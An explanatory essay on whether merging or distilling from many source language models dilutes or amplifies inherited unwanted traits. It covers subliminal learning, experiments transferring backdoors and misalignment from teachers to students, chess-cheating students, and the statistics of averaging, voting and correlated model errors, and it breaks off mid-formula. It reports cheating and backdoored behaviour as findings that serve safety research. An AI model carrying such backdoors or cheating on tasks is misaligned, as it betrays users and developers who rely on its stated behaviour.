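# Whether combining many source models dilutes or amplifies the unwanted traits they pass on

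## How a new model inherits traits from the models it is built from

Developers build many new language models partly from older ones. Some average the internal numbers of several existing models. Others train a new model to reproduce the predictions of several models, or on text that several models wrote. Any model used to build the new one is a *source model*. Developers want to combine the sources' skills, but the new model can also inherit their traits. A *trait* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and its strength is the rate at which the behaviour appears on a fixed set of prompts. Source models can have unwanted traits, such as a political bias, a hidden preference or a readiness to cheat at tasks.

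### Training, distillation and synthetic data

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Given any text, it computes *next-token probabilities*, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write text, software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the tokens of the training text a little more probable. The first round of training is long and uses a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* then continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion.

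*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to imitate another, the *teacher*. In the simplest form, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. The student can also train on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information because they show how likely every alternative was at each position. In "on-policy" distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. *Synthetic data* is the wider term for training text that models wrote, whether or not anyone wants the new model to resemble the models that wrote it.

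### Three places to combine sources

Developers can combine source models by merging their weights. *Command A* (2025) describes how the company Cohere built its model Command A this way. Cohere fine-tuned one general model to follow instructions, then trained six expert models from it, one each for code, safety, mathematics, many languages, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. It merged the six experts into a single model, a "soup". From the soup it trained six more experts by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), merged those as well, and finished with a round of polishing for style. The simplest merging method is *weight averaging*, in which each weight of the new model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the sources. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more modest use, averaging only the last six saved states of one training run.

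Predictions are another meeting place. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist teachers, each for a domain such as mathematics or programming, and distilled them on-policy into one student. Training lowers the quantity

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacher i)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's next-token probabilities lie from those of teacher i, and the factor wᵢ reflects how important that specialist is. Other developers have settled on similar designs in the same year, with seven specialists in *Motif 3* (2026) and twelve in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

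The third place where sources can be combined is the training data. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026), Kimi K3 produced the worked solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro the mathematical proofs, and GLM-5.2 the answers to competitive-programming problems, while Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models supplied chat responses. These models come from five companies, none of them NVIDIA. The larger of NVIDIA's two new models then learned from NVIDIA's own specialist teachers, so a single product can combine sources in more than one place. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) recommends another mixture, which first merges the weights of six specialists and then distils from them. Its student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

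A new model can also draw on source models indirectly, through a dataset that someone else generated with them. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes using a ready-made NVIDIA dataset whose contents were generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Visible inheritance

The obvious way for a new model (the student) to inherit a trait from a source model (the teacher) is to imitate examples that show it. A student trained on rambling answers will ramble too. Developers expect this and clean their data accordingly. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher for command-line tasks, describes removing "identity leaks" and discarding every response that contained Chinese characters. It also describes trying to keep the student from becoming too verbose by dropping the teacher's unfinished attempts.

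This kind of cleaning removes only what a filter can recognise, so it leaves in data that show no sign of the trait. Until 2025, most people would have assumed that such data were harmless.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can inherit a trait from training data that doesn't mention it. The researchers gave a model, the teacher, a standing instruction (a system prompt) to love owls. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and discarded every response that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining responses, without the instruction. The student's preference for owls increased. The same thing happened with other animals and with trees. In the later journal version, the student named the teacher's favourite more than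 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

This effect, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to the trait, is called *subliminal learning*. The owl example is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which tend to give malicious or dangerous answers, and their students became misaligned too. This happened both with number sequences from which the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and with step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems, filtered for correct and well-behaved solutions.

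Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the suspicion that the filters had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not tell, better than chance, which of them went with a trait. The Qwen2.5 result is stronger evidence against Hickok's suspicion, because those students should also have been able to pick up any overlooked hint about owls. The only different models that affected each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think it likely that both descend from the same saved state.

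So the condition seems to be that teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem in which this condition appears. It states that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are. For the simplest measure of error, the squared difference between outputs, the core of the reasoning is short. Let θ be the common starting weights and θ + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Jd, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student at θ that takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap of this change with d is

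d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

and a square cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, and it makes no difference whether the inputs concern owls or numbers. For a student with other starting weights the two factors J no longer match, the square disappears, and the overlap can have either sign.

The theorem covers only a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes thousands, and moving toward the teacher's weights overall does not guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait. However, the theorem does rule out the assumption that unrelated data must have unrelated effects.

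*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mechanical explanation. A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction every time, which slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including number sequences. A student can learn to reproduce these changes by adding a similar shift to its own activations, and that shift also produces the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why the changes have little effect on a student from another model family.

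### Replications and limits

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment, added politicians, actors and chess moves, and found that the effect varied widely by model and trait. In Qwen2.5-7B it was sometimes very large. A control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But training Qwen on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants, dogs or tigers made it *less* likely to name those animals. Gemma, a Google model, showed smaller effects than Qwen. Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none for any trait or task, and nobody yet knows why.

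The most sceptical reading came from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by the "rank". Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, and none in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the untouched model's 8.9%.

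The dependence on context does limit the original finding, but the claim about LoRA has not held up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer falls steadily as the rank rises. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the lowest-rank adapter named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference when the student had far more data. Developers usually train on much larger datasets than these experiments use, so the weak transfer under full fine-tuning is less reassuring than it seems.

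A favourite animal is also one of the simplest traits a model can have. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits pass from teacher to student as well. One was a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, the *trigger*. Their teachers answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on these teachers' number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on 0.0% of the others. The students acquired the link between the trigger and the behaviour even though the number sequences contained neither.

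Students also learned some of their teachers' skills. One teacher had special training in counting letters, and a student trained on its answers to ordinary, unrelated questions improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student partly learned the outputs of a small random neural network, which it could not have seen in earlier training. Students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Every student stayed well below its teacher. The letter-counting student learned from its teacher's text alone, while the others trained on the teacher's probabilities. The random network student needed those probabilities, because text alone taught it only the format of the answers. Text alone was enough to pass on the backdoor, but it took a dataset fifty times as large.

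Inherited traits can also carry over from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student model trained on number sequences to process the prompts in an image generator. The generator then drew the animal the student favoured more often.

### Is a shared starting point necessary?

Whether traits can pass between different models matters to anyone who combines sources from several companies. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass letter counting from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student, but the student's accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for the control. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models. It used Pythia, a family of small open models that exists in versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. When teacher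 and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points. Transfer through number sequences therefore doesn't strictly require a shared start, but the typical effect is tiny without one.

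With on-policy distillation, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found transfer in every condition, and it was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. Part of this transfer has a simpler explanation than subliminal learning. A teacher that supplies its full list of probabilities includes those for animal names, even where the text mentions no animal. When the comparison used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from it sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between Pythia models of two different sizes.

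The pipelines above differ in whether the source models share an origin with the new model. Cohere's experts all branch from one model, so any traits they have can pass through the hidden route. The outside models that wrote NVIDIA's training text have other origins, so their traits should reach the new model mainly through the text's visible content. Teachers that pass on probabilities, however, can influence even an unrelated student.

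Some inherited flaws may also be much broader than the data that first caused them. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples begins to behave badly in many other areas. The standard example is a model that becomes broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code. The misaligned teacher in Cloud and colleagues' mathematical reasoning experiment was a model of this kind.

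Nearly all of these experiments use one teacher and one student, while the developers' pipelines use six, ten or twelve source models, each with its own history and defects. If ten sources each have some flaw, does the new model inherit a tenth of each flaw, all of the flaws, or mainly the flaws the sources share?

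## What dilution and amplification mean, and the arithmetic of averaging

If a new model behaved exactly like the average of ten source models, it would show a flaw found in only one source at a tenth of the original rate, and it would show a flaw shared by all ten at full strength. Few ways of building a model produce exactly this average, but it is easy to calculate and gives a baseline for judging what other methods do.

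### Four outcomes

Suppose n source models show some trait at rates t₁ to tₙ on a fixed set of prompts. Let m be the mean of these rates and T the new model's rate. *Preservation* means that T is about equal to m, and *amplification* means that T is clearly higher than m.

*Dilution* happens when a trait is idiosyncratic, meaning that only one or a few sources have it. The new model shows the trait more weakly than those sources do, because the others lower the average. *Cancellation* happens when sources deviate in opposite directions. If one source favours the political left about as strongly as another favours the right, their average can be neutral.

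These terms can overlap. If one of ten teachers cheats on 50% of programming tasks and the other nine never cheat, their mean rate is 5%. A student that cheats on 5% of tasks shows dilution compared with the cheating teacher and preservation compared with the teachers' average. If the base model never cheated, a developer could also fairly complain that mixing the teachers gave the student a new flaw.

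### Compared with what?

The same ambiguity affects published results. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four copies of a Qwen model to identify what a user's request is asking for. They also trained each copy on medical questions, with harmful answers for one copy and sound answers for the other three. They then combined the sources by averaging the four LoRA add-ons and, separately, by training a fresh copy on the pooled data. Each model answered 16 medical questions five times, and another language model counted the bad answers.

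| Comparison | Bad answers out of 80 | Averaged weights (5 out of 80) | Pooled training (17 out of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst source | 39 | far lower | lower |
| Average source | 12.25 | lower | higher |
| The three sound sources | 2, 3 and 5 | about the same as the highest | far higher |
| Base model | 1 | slightly higher | far higher |

The pooled model showed the flaw less than half as often as the worst source, but seventeen times as often as the base model. By the definition above, this might count as mild amplification, but 80 answers are too few to tell. The 95% interval for the pooled model runs from 8.75% to 36.25%, and the average source's rate of 15.3% is well inside it.

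The right comparison depends on what the developer would have done instead. A developer who would have picked one source blindly should compare the mixture with the average rate of unwanted traits across sources, since that is the rate to expect from a blind pick. One deciding whether to fine-tune at all should compare it with the base model. A developer who already has a source known to be clean should compare it with a model trained on that source alone, and in that case mixing can easily make the unwanted traits worse.

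Averaging looks most favorable when the result is compared with the worst source. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, present it as a safety property that a weighted mean of teachers' probabilities is always below the highest of them, as long as one teacher with some weight is lower. This is true, but the guaranteed reduction can be very small. If nine teachers give an unsafe answer 50% of the time and a tenth gives it 49% of the time, the equally weighted mean is 49.9%, which still satisfies the property.

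### How much random deviation averaging removes

To see what averaging can remove, write each source's trait as

tᵢ = s + eᵢ

where s is the part that all the sources share, including whatever they kept from a common base model, and eᵢ is the source's own deviation, which may be positive or negative. The mean is then s plus the average of the deviations. Averaging leaves s exactly as it was. The deviations shrink to the extent that they point in different directions.

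How far they shrink depends on how closely the sources resemble each other. Imagine building the sources over and over with different data and different random choices, so that each trait varies with variance σ² around its expected value, and any two sources have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum adds up n terms of σ², one for each source, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

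Var(m) = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When the sources are uncorrelated, the variance of their mean is σ²/n and its typical deviation is σ/√n, so ten sources cut the deviation to about a third. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten sources cut it only to 0.61σ, and a million would still leave 0.55σ. The ρσ² term in the variance does not shrink as sources are added, because it comes from shared causes that push every source the same way.

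A convenient way to express this is the *effective number of sources*, the number of independent sources that would reduce random deviation as much as the actual ones do. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. The idea goes back at least to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who found that the ceilings on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". In the example that *Odds Law* (2026) gives, a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. Real correlations can be a good deal higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models acting as judges, which made the nine worth 2.18.

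The formula assumes that every source counts equally. If one of ten independent sources writes 70% of the training text and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective number of sources is two, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. A flaw that only the dominant source has, at a rate of 50%, then falls only to 35% in the average.

A more serious limitation is that the effective number describes only random scatter, not where the sources' traits are centred. Averaging preserves a lean that the sources share and makes a developer less likely to avoid it by chance. Suppose that models of some generation lean four points to the left on average, on a scale where zero is neutral, with a typical scatter of three points. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a developer who picks one source has about a 9% chance of getting a model that is neutral or leans right. The average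 of ten independent sources is still centred four points to the left, but its scatter is just under one point, so the chance of a neutral or right-leaning result falls below one in ten thousand.

### Flaws that nothing offsets

Deviations cancel only if they go in both directions, and many of the traits that matter for safety can deviate in only one. For example, the rate at which a model cheats on tasks can't fall below 0%. If one of n sources has such a flaw at rate r and the others are at zero, the mean is r/n, and the others can't bring it any lower because their rates can't be negative.

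Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that averaging the sources' probabilities for whole answers amounts to picking a source at random for each answer. With the ten teachers above, a user has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the one that cheats, and it cheats half the time, so the overall rate is 5%. The fall from 50% to 5% is a real improvement for an everyday flaw, but it may be worth little for a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the trigger can try again. At 5% per attempt, fourteen independent attempts give a better than even chance of success.

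Averaging also does not reduce the total amount of flawed behaviour. If each of ten sources shows a different flaw 50% of the time, their average shows all ten flaws, each 5% of the time. Someone who tests once for each flaw should expect an average of 0.5 failures from either a single source or the mixture.

Mixing sources changes how the risk is spread but not the expected rate of a flaw. Suppose each source independently has a one-in-ten chance of showing a certain flaw 50% of the time. A developer who uses one source has a 10% chance of getting the flaw at that 50% rate. With ten sources, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 65%, but the average rate across the sources is then usually only 5% or 10%. The expected rate is 5% in both cases. Mixing therefore helps with flaws that do serious damage only when they are frequent, but makes things worse for flaws that do their full damage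 at any rate above zero.

### Steps that can amplify

A plain mean of rates cannot amplify anything, since it equals m by definition. Amplification requires a step that responds unevenly to the rates, turning a small lead into a large one. The following table applies several such steps to two cases: the single cheating teacher among ten, and eleven teachers that each show some trait, such as a political lean, with probability 0.6. It assumes that every prompt allows two answers, all prompts are alike, and the teachers answer independently.

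| How the developer arrives at an answer | One teacher in ten at 50% | Eleven teachers at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the mean of the teachers' probabilities | 5% | 60% |
| Majority vote among one answer from each teacher | 0% | 75% |
| Always take the likeliest answer under the mean | 0% | 100% |
| A judge picks from one answer per teacher, and always prefers the trait | 50% | nearly 100% |

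Taking a majority vote and always choosing the likeliest answer both suppress the idiosyncratic trait and amplify the shared one. A developer who tested only for the cheating would conclude that voting makes models safer, and would miss that it amplifies the lean.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) makes the same distinction between sampling answers at random and always taking the most likely one. A model that has learned the right probabilities and samples from them reproduces a bias at its original rate. Always taking the most likely answer can amplify the bias, for example by turning a 60% preference into a 100% one. The difference is less sharp in practice, because some models that don't explicitly sample still behave much as if they did.

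A judge is any person or model that chooses among several candidate answers, and its effect depends on which answers it favors. The judge in the table favors answers with the trait, perhaps because code that cheats passes more tests. As a result, the trait appears in 50% of the chosen answers, the same rate as in the worst source, even though nine of the ten teachers are clean. A judge that rejected cheating would choose a clean answer whenever one was available.

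Thresholds inside the model can have a similar effect. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some internal score exceeds 1, and nine sources have a score of 0.8 while the tenth has 3.0. Only the tenth misbehaves, but the mean score is 1.02, so a new model with that score would misbehave every time. If the other nine had scored 0, the mean would have been 0.3 and the new model would not misbehave. Measuring only the sources' behaviour would not distinguish these cases, because the nine do not misbehave in either.

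This matters for weight averaging, which averages the numbers inside the models and affects their rates of behaviour only indirectly. The merged model's rate can be higher or lower than the average of its sources. In the medical experiment by Narang and colleagues, the merged model gave 5 bad answers, compared with a source average of 12.25. A threshold of this kind is one possible explanation.

### Majority votes and the need for independence

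The 75% in the table comes from adding up the chances that six or more of the eleven teachers show the trait:

P = Σ C(11, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k teachers out of eleven. The sum is 0.753. This is the calculation behind the *jury theorem* that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it concerns a choice between two options of which one is correct. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters are independent, then a larger (odd) number of voters makes a correct majority more likely, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

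The jury theorem is usually cited in praise of crowds, but it holds whether or not the option that voters favour is correct. The same proof shows that a large enough group of slightly left-leaning models will almost always produce a left-leaning majority. The group must be much larger when the lean is fainter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Long descriptions for some figures in Jury Theorems*, the probability of a correct majority passes 80% at 17 voters if each is right with probability 0.6, and at 1,771 voters if each is right with probability 0.51. Combining a handful of teachers will therefore amplify a very faint lean only slightly.

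Independence is the weak premise, because voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers using the same underlying model sorted speakers at city council meetings with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. A majority vote of independent voters with these accuracies would be right about 94% of the time, but the classifiers' majority vote was right 87.7% of the time.

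For a fixed set of language models and a fixed prompt, separate random draws are independent, so the calculation above is exact for that prompt. But the same prompts bring out the trait in all of the models. Suppose that all eleven teachers show the trait on the same 60% of prompts and never on the others. The majority then also shows it on 60% of prompts, so voting changes nothing. Suppose instead that each teacher shows it with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.3 on the other half. Each teacher's average is still 60%, but the majority shows the trait only 54% of the time, so voting slightly weakens it.

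*Odds Law* proves the general result for very large groups. Applied to traits, this means the rate under majority vote approaches the share of prompts on which the trait is more likely than not. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for repeated answers from a single model, where the vote settles on the answer that model gives most often to each question. To predict the effect of voting, a developer therefore needs to know how the trait is distributed over prompts as well as its overall rate.

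### Two ways to average probabilities

"Averaging" can mean different things when the sources supply probabilities. The arithmetic mean adds the teachers' probabilities for each token and divides by the number of teachers, n. The geometric mean multiplies them, takes the nth root, and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Statisticians call these linear and logarithmic *pooling*. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed an already large literature on ways of combining expert opinions.

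The choice often follows from the training objective without anyone making it deliberately. Narang and colleagues give the proof for two teachers, A and B, with probabilities p_A and p_B at some point in a text. If training minimises D(student ‖ A) + D(student ‖ B), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier, one can rewrite the sum as

2 · D(student ‖ G) − 2 log Z

where G is the rescaled geometric mean and Z is the total by which the rescaling divides. Z does not depend on the student, and a divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best possible student is G. With the arguments in the opposite order, D(A ‖ student) + D(B ‖ student), the best student is the arithmetic mean. DeepSeek's objective for its specialist teachers puts the student first, so it aims at a weighted geometric mean. Ordinary training on equal amounts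 of text from each teacher corresponds to the other order.

Averaging a flawed teacher A with a clean teacher B does not remove A's flaw under either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. Suppose that A raises a token's probability from its base value p₀ to (1 + δ)p₀, while B leaves it at p₀. The arithmetic mean is (1 + δ/2)p₀, which keeps half of the rise. The geometric mean is √(1 + δ) · p₀ / Z, which is at least √(1 + δ) · p₀ because the normalizing constant Z is at most 1. For a small rise, this lower bound is close to the arithmetic mean. If A moves a token from 10% to 12%, the arithmetic mean is 11% and the geometric mean is at least 10.95%.

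The arithmetic and geometric means differ greatly when the rise is large. If A moves a token from 0.1% to 50% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens alone, the arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean about 3%. This is because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, low probabilities have a strong influence in logarithmic pooling (geometric averaging), so one teacher that gives a token a very low probability can hold the result down. Geometric averaging should therefore be good at diluting a blatant flaw of one teacher, such as a fixed phrase that no other teacher would write. It should be much less useful against subliminal traits, if these consist of many slight shifts spread over everything the teacher writes.

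*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) places both rules in one family that runs from the minimum of the sources' probabilities, through the geometric and arithmetic means, to the maximum. Rules near the minimum require more agreement between sources. The strictest are consensus rules, which keep only what enough sources support.

Demanding agreement also has a drawback, because it can amplify what the sources agree on. Under arithmetic averaging, a token's result depends only on the probabilities the teachers give that token, whereas under geometric averaging it also depends on the other tokens, because the results are rescaled to sum to 100%. Suppose that teacher A gives three possible tokens probabilities of 40%, 59% and 1%, and teacher B gives them 39%, 1% and 60%. The teachers nearly agree on the first token but sharply disagree on the other two. The arithmetic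 mean for the first token is 39.5%. The geometric mean is 72%, far above either teacher's figure, because the disagreement greatly reduces the probabilities of the other two tokens.

This example also contradicts the general form of Flouro and Chadwick's safety property. They state it for every rule that yields valid probabilities, including geometric means, but their proof works only for weighted arithmetic means. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that with two possible tokens, geometric averaging is the same as averaging log-odds. The result then always stays between the two teachers. But a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so a student that learns the geometric mean of its teachers can show a shared trait more strongly than any of them, even without a vote, judge or threshold.

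## How much different models have in common

Ten models from ten companies might behave like ten independent sources, like one source copied ten times, or like something in between. Most studies of real models' independence have compared their mistakes, because mistakes are easy to score and a shared wrong answer is better evidence of similarity than a shared right one.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, Stanford's public leaderboard. The third contains 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

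For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third for random guessing. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. In the résumé task, they measured how far each model's ratings deviated from human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these deviations had a correlation of about 0.65.

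Random guessing is a weak comparison because question writers choose tempting wrong options, and two strangers would often fall for the same one. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that two average models from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies is therefore also picking models that tend to fail alike. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on misleading questions, which have one especially tempting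 wrong option.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.771. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.3. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so the result describes models several generations behind today's.

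Newer models on other tasks show lower correlations. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found an average of 0.46 among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 0.36 for 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so even judges from different families were far from independent.

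| Study | Sources | Mean error correlation | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Chen | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Spiro concludes that the three forecasters amount to a single oracle with some noise, but the correlation between their errors doesn't by itself support this. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for all three models, so an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes all three errors the same way. If half of the events happened, and the models' forecasts were random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, unrelated to each other or to the events, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Averaging the forecasts still removes little of their error, but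 much of that error may come from the unpredictability of the events.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common disposition. The error correlation doesn't reflect this shared bias, but averaging preserves it, so the combined forecast is still 11 points too high.

### Why votes among models disappoint

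If models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can't correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

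The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and a majority of independent voters that accurate would be correct about 98% of the time. The actual vote was correct 84.3% of the time, and correlation between the models explains most of the gap. Unequal skill also contributed to the vote's loss to Gemini, since the weakest model was right only 57.7% of the time and its vote counted as much as the strongest model's. The vote was still better than picking a model at random, beating the average accuracy by almost ten points and outscoring 11 of the 15 models.

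Problems with the questions also caused some of the shared failures. Manrique and colleagues found that several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models didn't have or on a court ruling too recent for their training data. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Every measurement of correlated errors probably includes some failures of this kind.

People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than models' errors. In Kohli's tests, nine model judges decided how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Across three datasets, the models' effective number of votes was between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people. The best single judge matched or beat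 the panel every time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Voting across different models can help when they are similarly accurate. Chen tried all 455 combinations of three models from the pool of 15, and the vote did worse than the best of the three by an average of 2 percentage points on the easier questions and 10 points on the harder ones. But when Chen used models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The panel of judges in *SynthAVE* also did better than any single judge.

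### What pairwise correlations leave out

No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. Chen measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%.

Pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If the three are fully independent, all of them fail together 12.5% of the time. If the third is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together 25% of the time. If it is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is, they never all fail together. Every pair is uncorrelated in all three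 cases, so the effective number of sources, which uses only pairwise correlations, is always three.

Chen attributes the excess to questions that every model gets wrong. Some of these may have had faulty answer keys or been misgraded by the automatic grader, since the best model's score of 83.6% is surprisingly low for 2026. Shared failures also depend on the format of the questions. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, the models never all failed together. When Chen asked 79 of the questions without the options, all the models failed on 10. With several options and many models, at least one model usually guesses right, so multiple-choice tests can hide a shared gap in knowledge.

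The same reasoning applies to unwanted traits. If every source shows the trait on some prompts, choosing among their answers can't avoid it on those prompts. The sources' pairwise similarity isn't enough to determine how many such prompts there are.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing more varied sources may also achieve less than expected. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

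p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

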